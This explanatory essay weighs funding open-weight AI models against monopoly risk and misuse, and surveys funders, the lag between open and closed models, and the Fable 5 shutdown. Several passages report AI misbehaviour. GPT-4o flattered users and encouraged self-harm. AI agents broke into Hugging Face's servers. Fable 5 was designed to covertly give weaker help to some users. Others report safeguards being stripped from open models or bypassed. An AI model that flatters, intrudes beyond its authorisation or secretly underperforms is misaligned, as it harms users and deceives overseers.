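# Funding open AI models to prevent a monopoly, and the misuse risk that comes with it

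## What is the bet on open AI, and why might it widen misuse?

Anyone can download the weights of an open AI model and run it without asking its developer. Some foundations, donors, companies and governments fund, publish or lobby for these models because they fear that a few firms or states will otherwise control the technology. This is a bet because some people who download a model want to do harm, and the developer cannot stop them once they have the weights.

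### What a developer gives up with the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable computers. They are expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

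The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and people can use the model only through the developer's service, such as an app. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download, run and modify. In CBS News's *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper, saying that some companies control your dealings with the helper and others let you take it home. Both categories include different degrees of access, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the important boundary at the point where the weights become downloadable and developers lose their remaining operational control.

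The company that runs a closed service can see what people ask of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the closed Claude models, disrupted operations in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In the biology cases, Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to governments and other AI laboratories, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. If the same people had run a downloaded model on their own hardware, no company would have had records to search. Even with monitoring, some groups ran whole hacking campaigns with Claude before Anthropic caught them, and Anthropic cannot count the groups it missed. A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can still monitor its own customers,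 as the explainer *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* notes.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and closed services add filters that check each exchange and block those that look harmful. Someone running their own copy of a model can leave out the filters and remove the trained refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards, and they think someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough effort.

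Much of an open model's appeal is that people are free to alter it. Bengio and colleagues mention versions for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. But a developer tests one model before release, and people then use many altered versions of it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a good test result for the original is weak evidence about those versions.

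A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot recall gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model, and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined users can find copies elsewhere.

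### Open weights are less than open source, and only one way to spread control

People often call these models "open source", but most public releases don't meet the Open Source Initiative's standard. *The Open Source AI Definition* requires developers to share the weights, along with the code and information about the data used to make them. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code.

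The missing parts matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to rebuild a model or check what it learned from, but much less to someone who wants to misuse it, because the weights are enough to run and alter it. Licence terms also do not stop anyone willing to ignore them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

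Control over AI can also spread without anyone publishing weights. A government can build public computing centres for researchers, competition authorities can block mergers, and investors can back more developers, including closed ones. Advocates often ask for several of these measures at once. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and many other companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July open letter on Microsoft's site that warns against early restrictions on open models and requests wider access to computing and shared training data. An anti-concentration grant is money or advocacy meant to spread control over AI by any of these routes.

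### How release could keep power from concentrating

Power concentration means a few firms, governments or individuals using AI to gain lasting control over others. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar worries that technologies for surveillance, persuasion and control could let small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule.

Supporters of open release argue that it counters monopoly by giving customers more suppliers. When a developer publishes the weights of a capable model, other companies can host it, adapt it and sell services built on it without paying to train their own. Customers can also keep a copy, which no supplier can change or take away. The few companies at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) then have less to threaten others with, as does any government that pressures those companies. The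 July letter makes the commercial half of this argument and adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later, the US government ordered it to deny both to all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for every customer, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Provos (2026) argued in *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* that the episode showed resilience needs a model nobody else can recall. Provos also objected to Anthropic's disclosed policy of having Fable 5 covertly give weaker help to people developing frontier language models, which the company dropped within days. The Stimson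 Center, a Washington think tank, argued in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* that restrictions on access need scrutiny for their effect on the concentration of power as well as on technical grounds.

The episode is good evidence that customers depend on their suppliers, but weaker evidence for the last step of the argument. Rival closed models stayed online, as did Anthropic's older ones, so a customer with accounts at two companies could have kept working without downloading an open model. And keeping a business's software running does not stop a company or state from gaining lasting control over other people.

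### How the same release could widen misuse

Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, such as attacks with pathogens, hacking, fraud or abuse imagery. The argument that open models widen misuse also starts with a developer publishing weights. Only one person needs to remove the safeguards, because the altered copy can spread like the original, and people who lack the skill to remove them can use that copy. Nobody sees their requests, so nobody bans them or alerts the authorities. More people can then do serious harm, and some of them try.

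Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave much the same reasons in a July 2026 company post, writing that open-weight models are hard to guard, hard to monitor and impossible to withdraw. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories sell the chips, hosting and software that people use to run open ones, so their commercial interests do not help much in deciding whom to believe.

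The argument matters more when a model gives more uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. A model that only repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift, even without safeguards. The other tools include models already in circulation, so assessors refer to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology make possible.

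The largest models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which limits the danger somewhat. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the added risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models by July 2025, but they warn against taking that as evidence of safety. Misuse short of catastrophe is already happening. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

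### Both arguments rest on the developer's loss of control

Casper and colleagues trace both the benefits and the dangers of open weights to one property: people can use and adapt the models without central control. The events of June 2026 show how hard it is to keep the benefits without the dangers. The government issued its order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary coding work. Because Anthropic controlled the service, it could give the fix to every user, and it could also cut every user off. Had Fable 5 been an open-weight model, neither the order nor the new filter would have affected copies that people had already downloaded.

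Researchers have known about this trade-off since at least 2019. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a paper from that year in which Whittlestone and Ovadya weighed malicious use against concentration of power when discussing what to publish.

A funder that worries about both monopoly and misuse may become a portfolio holder, which is a funder, company or government that pays both for spreading AI and for preventing its misuse. For example, a family foundation might fund a university group that publishes downloadable models, so that rural clinics and small firms need not rely on three big suppliers. It might also fund a scheme in which companies that make DNA to order check each order for pieces of dangerous viruses. Such screening is a defensive technology, a tool that makes attacks fail whoever has AI. Each grant is defensible by itself, but if the model that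 the clinics use also helps a would-be attacker, the screening scheme has more to catch, and the foundation has paid for part of the extra work.

### What would have to be true for the bet to be worth making

The bet on open AI is contested for models near the frontier, but much less so for weak ones. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing frontier weights, would leave less capable models open.

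For that bet to succeed, the downloaded model has to be a substitute for the closed one. The lag between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it must be short, and developers must keep publishing, since a downloaded copy remains available but goes out of date. Users also need hardware that can run the models. If only large organisations can run the best open-weight models, a release gives small users little independence and most would-be attackers little capability. Cheaper computing would increase both that independence and that capability.

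Funding open models also helps only if the concentration of power that funders fear comes from limited access to models. Amodei mainly worries that an authoritarian government could train a superior model and use it for military dominance or for repression at home. It could do so in secret, and it is hard to see how downloadable models elsewhere would prevent it. Even where access is the problem, funders need a reason to prefer open weights to public computing or a second closed supplier. Either of those can spread control while leaving someone able to fix or withdraw a model.

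The bet also requires the added misuse to be smaller than the harm the release averts, which depends heavily on whether defenders gain as much as attackers. The letter's signatories say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. One incident gives this some support. CBS News reported that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, used open-weight models to investigate after AI agents from OpenAI broke into its servers, because the safeguards on closed models had blocked the work. Amodei doubts that the point holds generally, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while defences against it would take years to build. Both could be right, since openness might favour defenders in software and attackers in biology. A funder would then have to judge the bet separately for each capability.

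A developer can postpone an open release but not undo one, so a funder who is unsure how dangerous a model is has a reason to wait for more tests. That reason no longer holds if a few firms or a government could lock in control of AI in the meantime, because lasting control may be as hard to reverse as a release. Funding a frontier release now is therefore justified only if such control is close enough that waiting for the tests would do more harm than releasing without them.

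## Who pays for open models and broad diffusion, and what do they say it is for?

### OpenAI began as a donor-funded bet on openness

In December 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other donors committed $1 billion to OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory. OpenAI (2015) announced that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish papers and code. The announcement did not mention monopoly, but some readers thought the aim was to prevent one. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) had a subtitle about open-sourcing AI to prevent "an AI superpower takeover".

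The founders seem to have had misuse in mind as well. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on AI risk. In that copy, OpenAI says it wants AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". OpenAI's current page omits the word "safely".

Training costs made the plan hard to carry out. Donors gave OpenAI about $137 million over its first four years, about a third of it from Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a capped return, because it expected to need "billions of dollars" for computing and staff. It soon released GPT-3, the language model that led to ChatGPT, but not the source code. OpenAI has since published some open-weight models, but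 it mostly sells access to closed ones.

Stella Biderman, who runs the small non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told the Chronicle that foundations ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?"

### What the money buys matters more than the motive

Backers of open AI often use similar language about serving the many rather than the few, but they fund very different things. Funding most clearly adds to the risk of catastrophic misuse when it helps release the weights of a model that can do more than those people can already download. Paying for a Swahili speech dataset, a small phone model, a chatbot audit or a lobbying campaign does not make a stronger model available.

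Software that makes existing models easier to run falls in between. It may help fraudsters as well as hospitals, but it does not make the models better at designing a virus.

### Foundations pay for research, advocacy and language data

The largest pledge is $500 million over five years, made in October 2025 by Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network. The members want to reduce wealthy developers' influence over how AI evolves, according to AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers’ influence with $500 million*. Each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists, work, and personal security. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, contrasted this approach with investing to make language models as big and fast as possible.

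The $500 million is split between grants that Humanity AI's members make individually, in coordination with each other, and a shared fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. In May 2026, the shared fund announced its first round of funding, worth more than $18 million. About $10 million of that was for a later open call, and $8 million went to named organisations.

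The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists nine organisations that received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Pulitzer Center, which helps journalists report on AI. Another $3 million pays for AI Civics, a programme that will bring communities together in libraries to discuss how people should build and use AI. None of the listed grants funds training or releasing a model, so they don't give attackers a model to download. They still count as anti-concentration grants because they could spread control over AI through regulation or public pressure.

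Current AI is a non-profit that works more closely with the technology. It launched at France's AI summit in early 2025, and the French government has put in €100 million. Ford and MacArthur, both members of Humanity AI, also support it, as do Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* puts total commitments at more than $400 million and the group's target at $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, wants a public alternative to private models that is free to anyone, much like the web. The backers do not expect a financial return.

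Current AI awarded its first grants, worth $3.2 million in total, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. That is less than 1% of what its backers have committed. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory, and tools for auditing AI systems. Current AI also worked with the Indian government's language unit on a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection.

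Current AI's largest product so far is Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks, each supplying a part such as the model or the computing power. Assembling a chatbot this way makes AI capabilities easier to access but creates few new ones. Current AI also wants to build a full set of open technology, from chips to apps, and has agreed to build part of it with Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. If it raised the full $2.5 billion and spent most of it on training, it would be a serious developer of open models, but its grants so far give little sign that it will do so.

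Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is also working with existing models. In September 2026 it announced $5 million for a project with Mila, a Canadian research institute, and the Canadian government backed the project too. Mozilla says the hard part is turning a raw open model into something that a hospital or small manufacturer can run securely, so the partners are building a free package that does this. The package addresses a weakness in the strategy of funding open models, since a downloaded model gives independence only to people who can run it.

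Foundations have a practical reason to avoid training models. Mike Kubzansky, who led Omidyar Network in early 2025, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that philanthropy cannot compete on capital spending and should pay for AI's "seat belts and catalytic converters", such as auditing systems and tools to detect deepfakes. Omidyar is one of the two foundations leading a campaign against developers' influence, but it had also bought a stake in Anthropic, a closed frontier developer, aiming to hold it to its ethical commitments.

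### Non-profit laboratories struggle to pay for large models

EleutherAI began as an online chat group whose members, including Biderman, were angry that OpenAI had changed course and kept GPT-3 closed. They built an open alternative, and the group became a non-profit in early 2023. Biderman mainly objected to developers deciding who gets to study their models. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, Biderman asked for more funding for open research and warned about growing secrecy and privatisation.

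EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million in early 2025. Its backers included Omidyar Network, two AI companies and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds research on AI's risks. A venture capitalist had offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI if it gave up its charitable status, but Biderman refused. Because it had so little money, EleutherAI stopped trying to build the largest open models. It now studies how AI systems make decisions and maintains training datasets and software that other researchers use.

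The laboratory's funding is harder to classify than a grant to a journalism centre because its training software can help someone else build a stronger model. The money may therefore add some risk indirectly. But developers with billions of dollars can write their own training software, and a laboratory this small probably has little effect on how quickly they advance.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, still trains its own models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is contributing $75 million, and the chip company Nvidia $77 million, for Ai2 to build fully open models for scientists. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* reports that some of the five-year award is infrastructure rather than cash. NSF says the funding is for scientific discovery and American leadership in AI. It doesn't give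 preventing a monopoly as a reason, though that may be a side effect.

This money does pay for model weights, but they probably don't add much catastrophic risk. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's Olmo models, thought they had been influential even though they were far from the frontier, even among models of similar size (*Farewell Ai2*, Interconnects). Chinese developers already publish stronger models, so someone who wanted the most capable model to misuse would have better options. Olmo is valuable because other researchers can see how Ai2 trained it and build on the method.

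Ai2's philanthropic money may be moving away from building models. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cites people with knowledge of the situation who said the fund would stop giving Ai2 a general annual sum and judge individual proposals instead. They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said its strategies were still under development.

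Farhadi left in March 2026 and soon joined Microsoft with several colleagues, including a co-leader of the Olmo project. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". OpenAI's leaders came to much the same view in 2019 and raised private capital in response. Ai2 has remained a non-profit, and its board has questioned whether trying to keep up is the best use of donations.

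Lambert also runs the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign that doesn't pay for models itself. In Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, he described it as a community movement and said he was not raising funds or starting an organisation. The campaign calls for investment in American open models because the US has been losing ground to China, although Lambert also names concentration of power as a motive for his own work. It supports its case with data from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks who builds and uses about 1,500 open language models.

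### Two plans that could pay for stronger weights

Sentient Foundation (2026) is a non-profit launched in February to prevent any single entity from controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In June it announced a $42 million programme for people building AGI in the open. Sachi Kamiya, its director of venture and growth, accused a few companies of trying to become "the OPEC of intelligence", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries.

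Researchers and independent developers can apply to Sentient Foundation for grants without giving up any ownership, and startups can apply for investment. The foundation announced one sum for both, so it is unclear how much is charity. It is also unclear how much will fund models, because an applicant has to make only one essential part of a project open, and that part could be a model, an app or a testing tool. The entire programme is smaller than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give as the cost of developing one leading model. Sentient could therefore fund useful improvements to open models, but it could not pay for a new frontier model by itself.

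Andy Konwinski is a venture capitalist who co-founded the technology companies Databricks and Perplexity. In June 2026, his *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* proposed a "research commons" where scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. It would need frontier-scale computing, state-of-the-art models and both public and philanthropic money. Konwinski concedes that it would still have less money than the biggest companies, but hopes this would push researchers towards methods those companies overlook.

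Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he says he does not want openness at all costs. But he argues that people make technology safe by finding and correcting errors, which works better when more researchers can look. This is a good argument for giving more researchers access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access. Konwinski does not say whether the commons would publish the weights of its best models. It could instead let approved researchers study a model on its own computers. If it published a frontier model's weights, that would be the clearest case of donors paying for added misuse risk.

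The Laude Institute, which Konwinski launched, has so far spent money on its Moonshots competition instead. The competition gave eight teams seed grants, then chose four to run larger laboratories. The Center for Edge Medicine (2026), one of the four, won $10 million to develop AI methods and open infrastructure for health care outside the clinic. The competition also covered scientific discovery, civic discourse and retraining workers.

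In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises NSF for putting $17.25 million of public money into Moonshots, a competition that he thinks runs science like a startup accelerator and favours topics that industry prefers. His criticism is awkward for a campaign against concentrated power, because somebody would also have to decide which scientists get the computers in a research commons. If a few technology investors decided, they would hold some of the gatekeeping power that Konwinski objects to.

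### Companies pay for the strongest open models

Far more money for strong open models comes from companies and their investors. Nvidia builds its own open models, called Nemotron, and has become one of the biggest backers of other open-weight developers, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Nvidia has invested in Reflection AI, Poolside and Thinking Machines Lab. Before releasing its first open model, Reflection had raised more than $2 billion, nearly fifty times the size of Sentient's programme.

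Some of these companies give the same reason as the foundations. Eiso Kant, Poolside's co-chief executive, described its turn to open models as the only ideological decision the company had ever made. In Newcomer's *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI*, he compared three companies' hold on AI to a few firms controlling the electricity grid. Kant may well mean it, but Poolside also needs a reason for customers to choose it over those three. The investor Bill Gurley described the commercial appeal more bluntly: "Anyone not at the model layer wants this to happen."

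The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also gives grants to small open-source projects without taking a stake. When it announced the programme, the firm listed "removing censorship from LLM [large language model] outputs" among the kinds of work that lacked resources. People who do this retrain a model to refuse fewer requests. They may only want it to discuss politics or sex, but the same retraining can also stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

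A grant for that work would be hard to classify as funding either stronger weights or everything else. The work doesn't train a stronger model, but it could add more misuse than Ai2's whole science project by making an already capable model more compliant. The firm's later grants look less worrying. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) describes a third batch that mostly supports ways of measuring and testing models.

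### What the signatories of the July letter want

Companies also use their influence to support open models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the open letter on Microsoft's site by 3 August 2026, ten days after its publication. The letter's requests are all addressed to policymakers, and it does not commit any signatory to fund or publish a model.

The signatories expect open weights to increase competition in chips, cloud services and apps, as well as among model developers, and to push prices down. They also say customers should be able to keep the knowledge they build up while using AI, without handing it to one supplier. On safety, they argue that closed models can fail or be breached in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them makes such a failure worse.

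The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", such as modified versions that are hard to trace. Its main reply is that defenders need comparable models. It mentions cyberattackers but not biological weapons, the case where that reply is hardest to make. Konwinski, who wants much the same future, does mention biological weapons.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from limiting open models over safety concerns. argmin's *Public Intelligence*, a blog post by an academic supporter of open models, attributes it to fear of a protectionist ban on Chinese ones. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban and decided against it, though that does not show that the letter changed the outcome. The argmin post urges the signatories to go further by supporting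 models with open code and training data, and by sharing the cost of the computers. The blogger thinks this would take a tiny fraction of their reserves.

Many signatories would make money if the government took their advice. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and each additional model people run increases demand for chips, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out about Nvidia. Together AI and CoreWeave rent out the computers that run open models. Y Combinator and General Catalyst invest in startups, many of which would otherwise buy AI from a few closed suppliers. Konwinski's two companies, Databricks and Perplexity, also signed.

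The letter's defence of distillation also suits many of its signatories. Distillation, which means training one model partly on the outputs of another, can help a developer catch up without repeating all of the leader's work. The signatories distinguish it from unlawful copying, but a broad right to distil would be very useful to anyone trying to match a closed model.

Google and OpenAI fit the commercial explanation less well. Both mostly offer closed models, and cheap open ones could reduce OpenAI's profits as it prepares to sell shares to the public. They signed during the weekend after the letter was published. They may agree with it, but signing did not oblige them to release anything. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position three days later. Some signatories, such as EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation, have much less to sell, so commercial interest does not explain the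 whole list.

These interests affect which kinds of concentration the signatories want to reduce, though they don't make the arguments false. After the letter, Nvidia formed an alliance with more than 25 other companies to call for regulatory support for open models. If the alliance succeeds and most of the resulting models run on Nvidia's chips, control over models will spread and Nvidia's position will grow stronger.

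### Very little traceable charity buys stronger weights

The table compares the announced sums with what the money is known to buy. It includes public and corporate funding to show the difference in scale.

| Backer | Sum announced | Known use | Does it buy stronger weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Research, advocacy, journalism and public education | Not in the first pooled grants |
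| Current AI | Over $400 million | Language data, offline tools and auditing | Not in the first grants |
| Sentient Foundation | $42 million | Grants and investments for partly open projects | Possibly; the split is unknown |
| Mozilla, with Mila | $5 million | A package for running existing models | No |
| NSF and Nvidia, through Ai2 | $152 million | Fully open models for science | It buys weights, but probably behind the frontier |
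| Investors in Reflection AI | Over $2 billion | Open-weight models | That is the company's aim |

The first four rows total roughly $950 million. That overstates the charitable funding, because Current AI's total includes French public money and corporate contributions, and some of Ford's and MacArthur's money may count towards both of the largest pledges.

The announcements give a specific purpose for only about $16 million of the money, and none of that $16 million is for building more capable models. The $8 million from Humanity AI's shared fund is for research, advocacy, journalism and education. Mozilla's $5 million is for making existing models easier to run, and Current AI's $3.2 million is for datasets, local tools and audits.

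These announcements don't show how the other 98% will be divided. Given its five areas, Humanity AI is unlikely to spend its share, which is more than half of the total, on training models. Current AI and Sentient have more freedom to fund models, and a single large grant from either could change the proportions.

Ai2 is the main exception among the charities, since Allen's estate spent years paying for a laboratory that trained and released open models. Its models were well behind the frontier, and the donor now seems to prefer other work. On this evidence, philanthropy is mostly not responsible for dangerous open models. Investors who expect a return, rather than philanthropists, are also funding the effort to build an independent rival to the frontier companies.

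## Do open weights keep power from concentrating?

People who fear that a few will control AI can have quite different things in mind, and publishing a model helps with some of them much more than others. There are four kinds of concentration to test it against:

- Market power is a supplier's ability to charge high prices because its customers have nowhere else to go or would find it costly to switch.
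- Cut-off power is the ability of a supplier, or the government above it, to refuse or withdraw access.
- State dominance is one country's lasting military or economic advantage over others through AI.
- Seizure of power is a small group taking control of a country, or of more than one, with models that nobody else has.

All four depend on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

### The lag is about four months on public tests and longer on private ones

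The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. The estimated gap in points grew from about 7 to 8, which is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The uncertainty range for the newer estimate is 7 to 11, so the gap may not have grown.

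Epoch AI's test is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and looked at individual models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The model had not changed, but an open model falls another day behind every day until somebody publishes a better one. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

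Other estimates of the gap are similar, though they differ on whether it is narrowing. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In Epoch AI's averages, the gap widened slightly.

There are two reasons to think the real gap is larger. First, developers of open models seem to tune them harder to public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Second, nobody outside a laboratory can test a model it hasn't released, and Epoch AI says leading closed laboratories sometimes keep their most capable models back for safety, commercial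 or competitive reasons. These unreleased models hardly matter to customers comparing prices, who can't buy them, but they matter a great deal if the worry is what a laboratory's own leaders might do with them.

### Open models are cheap, but closed developers still attract most of the money

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within hours it became the first Chinese model to lead a widely watched coding leaderboard. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.95 per task in one set of tests, compared with $2.75 for Anthropic's Fable and $0.04 for the best model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

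Some of that difference comes from competition between hosts. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (word fragments that models process) for a smaller model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. This is the clearest example of open weights reducing a supplier's pricing power.

But competition between hosts can't explain K3's price, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights when testers measured the price. K3 was also a somewhat weaker model than Fable, and Chinese developers design many of their models to run cheaply because American restrictions limit their supply of advanced chips. So the price gap between open and closed models overstates how much money openness saves.

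Usage has shifted quickly on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. In May 2026, its customers used top American and top Chinese models about equally. In June, before K3 appeared, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled. By August, eight of the ten most used models were open-weight, according to the September edition of Mozilla's report on open AI.

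Revenue is split very differently from usage. Closed providers took 96% of the money spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That figure is a year older than the usage count, so the share may have fallen since. Still, a model that costs a few cents per job can lead in usage and earn very little. OpenRouter's customers also sought out a choice of models, so they probably switch more readily than a bank or a ministry would.

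Investors haven't acted as if open models were about to wipe out the leaders' profits. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. Its writer suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek might ruin the funds that had bet on frontier labs, but concedes that both companies have since released much stronger models and massively increased their revenue. The 60% share doesn't measure pricing power, because frontier training would require enormous sums even in a competitive market. The figure also predates K3, though investors already knew about DeepSeek when they committed the money.

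The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people who predict that AI will become a cheap commodity are exaggerating. In *On Kimi K3*, he guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, would do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and would usually lose to the top closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts a split market, with open models gaining in repetitive automation while closed laboratories may pull ahead by training directly on user feedback. Developers of downloaded models mostly don't get that feedback, for the same reason they can't see misuse.

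Openness may do more to reduce lock-in than to lower prices, which has some value even to customers who pay no less. A company that has built its software around an open model can move to another host and keep the same model, including any version it has adapted, while a company leaving a closed supplier usually has to change models and test everything again.

### A copy nobody can switch off is usually a weaker model

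The Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026 made the power to cut off access to a model a practical concern. According to the Hindustan Times article, unpredictable American decisions about access to models like Fable pushed users towards Chinese open-weight alternatives. Scott Alexander considers this concern the best argument for open weights. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he calls them "the only way an AI can truly be the user's property" and compares people who depend on closed models to serfs.

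Open models are easy to obtain but can be hard to run. The files for Kimi K3 are about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving the model lists at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. A popular alternative setup needs at least eight of Nvidia's expensive GB300 chips, and more for heavy use. Mozilla describes K3 as open but says most people who have a copy can't run it.

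Someone with modest hardware has to use a less capable model. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Tom's Hardware notes that these gaps are larger than the four-month gap in its own headline. A hospital with a single server can therefore run a model that no company can withdraw, but K3 is too large for it.

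Most users of the largest models will instead rent them from a cloud company. If one host drops a customer, another can supply the identical model the same day. This protects users if a company refuses to serve them, but not if a government orders every host in the country to stop. Some officials in the Trump administration reportedly wanted to put Chinese developers on trade blacklists or warn American companies against using their models. If the government had ordered hosts to drop those models, only Americans with their own hardware or access to a foreign host could have relied on keeping them.

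Supporters of open weights can reasonably reply that a fallback doesn't have to be the best model. A business that could run a six-month-old model at a tolerable cost can refuse an unreasonable demand from its supplier, even if it never uses the fallback. Universities or hospitals can also share a cluster that none of them could afford alone. These replies are convincing for everyday work such as summarising records, but weaker where success depends on having the newest model, such as defending a network against attackers who have it.

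### Publishing weights does not spread the computing power behind them

In 2016, Alexander and others objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because they expected that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who had one could run their own frontier laboratory. Alexander now thinks that expectation was wrong, because progress turned out to depend on computing power and large-scale training. People with an open-weight model can "use it but not improve upon it".

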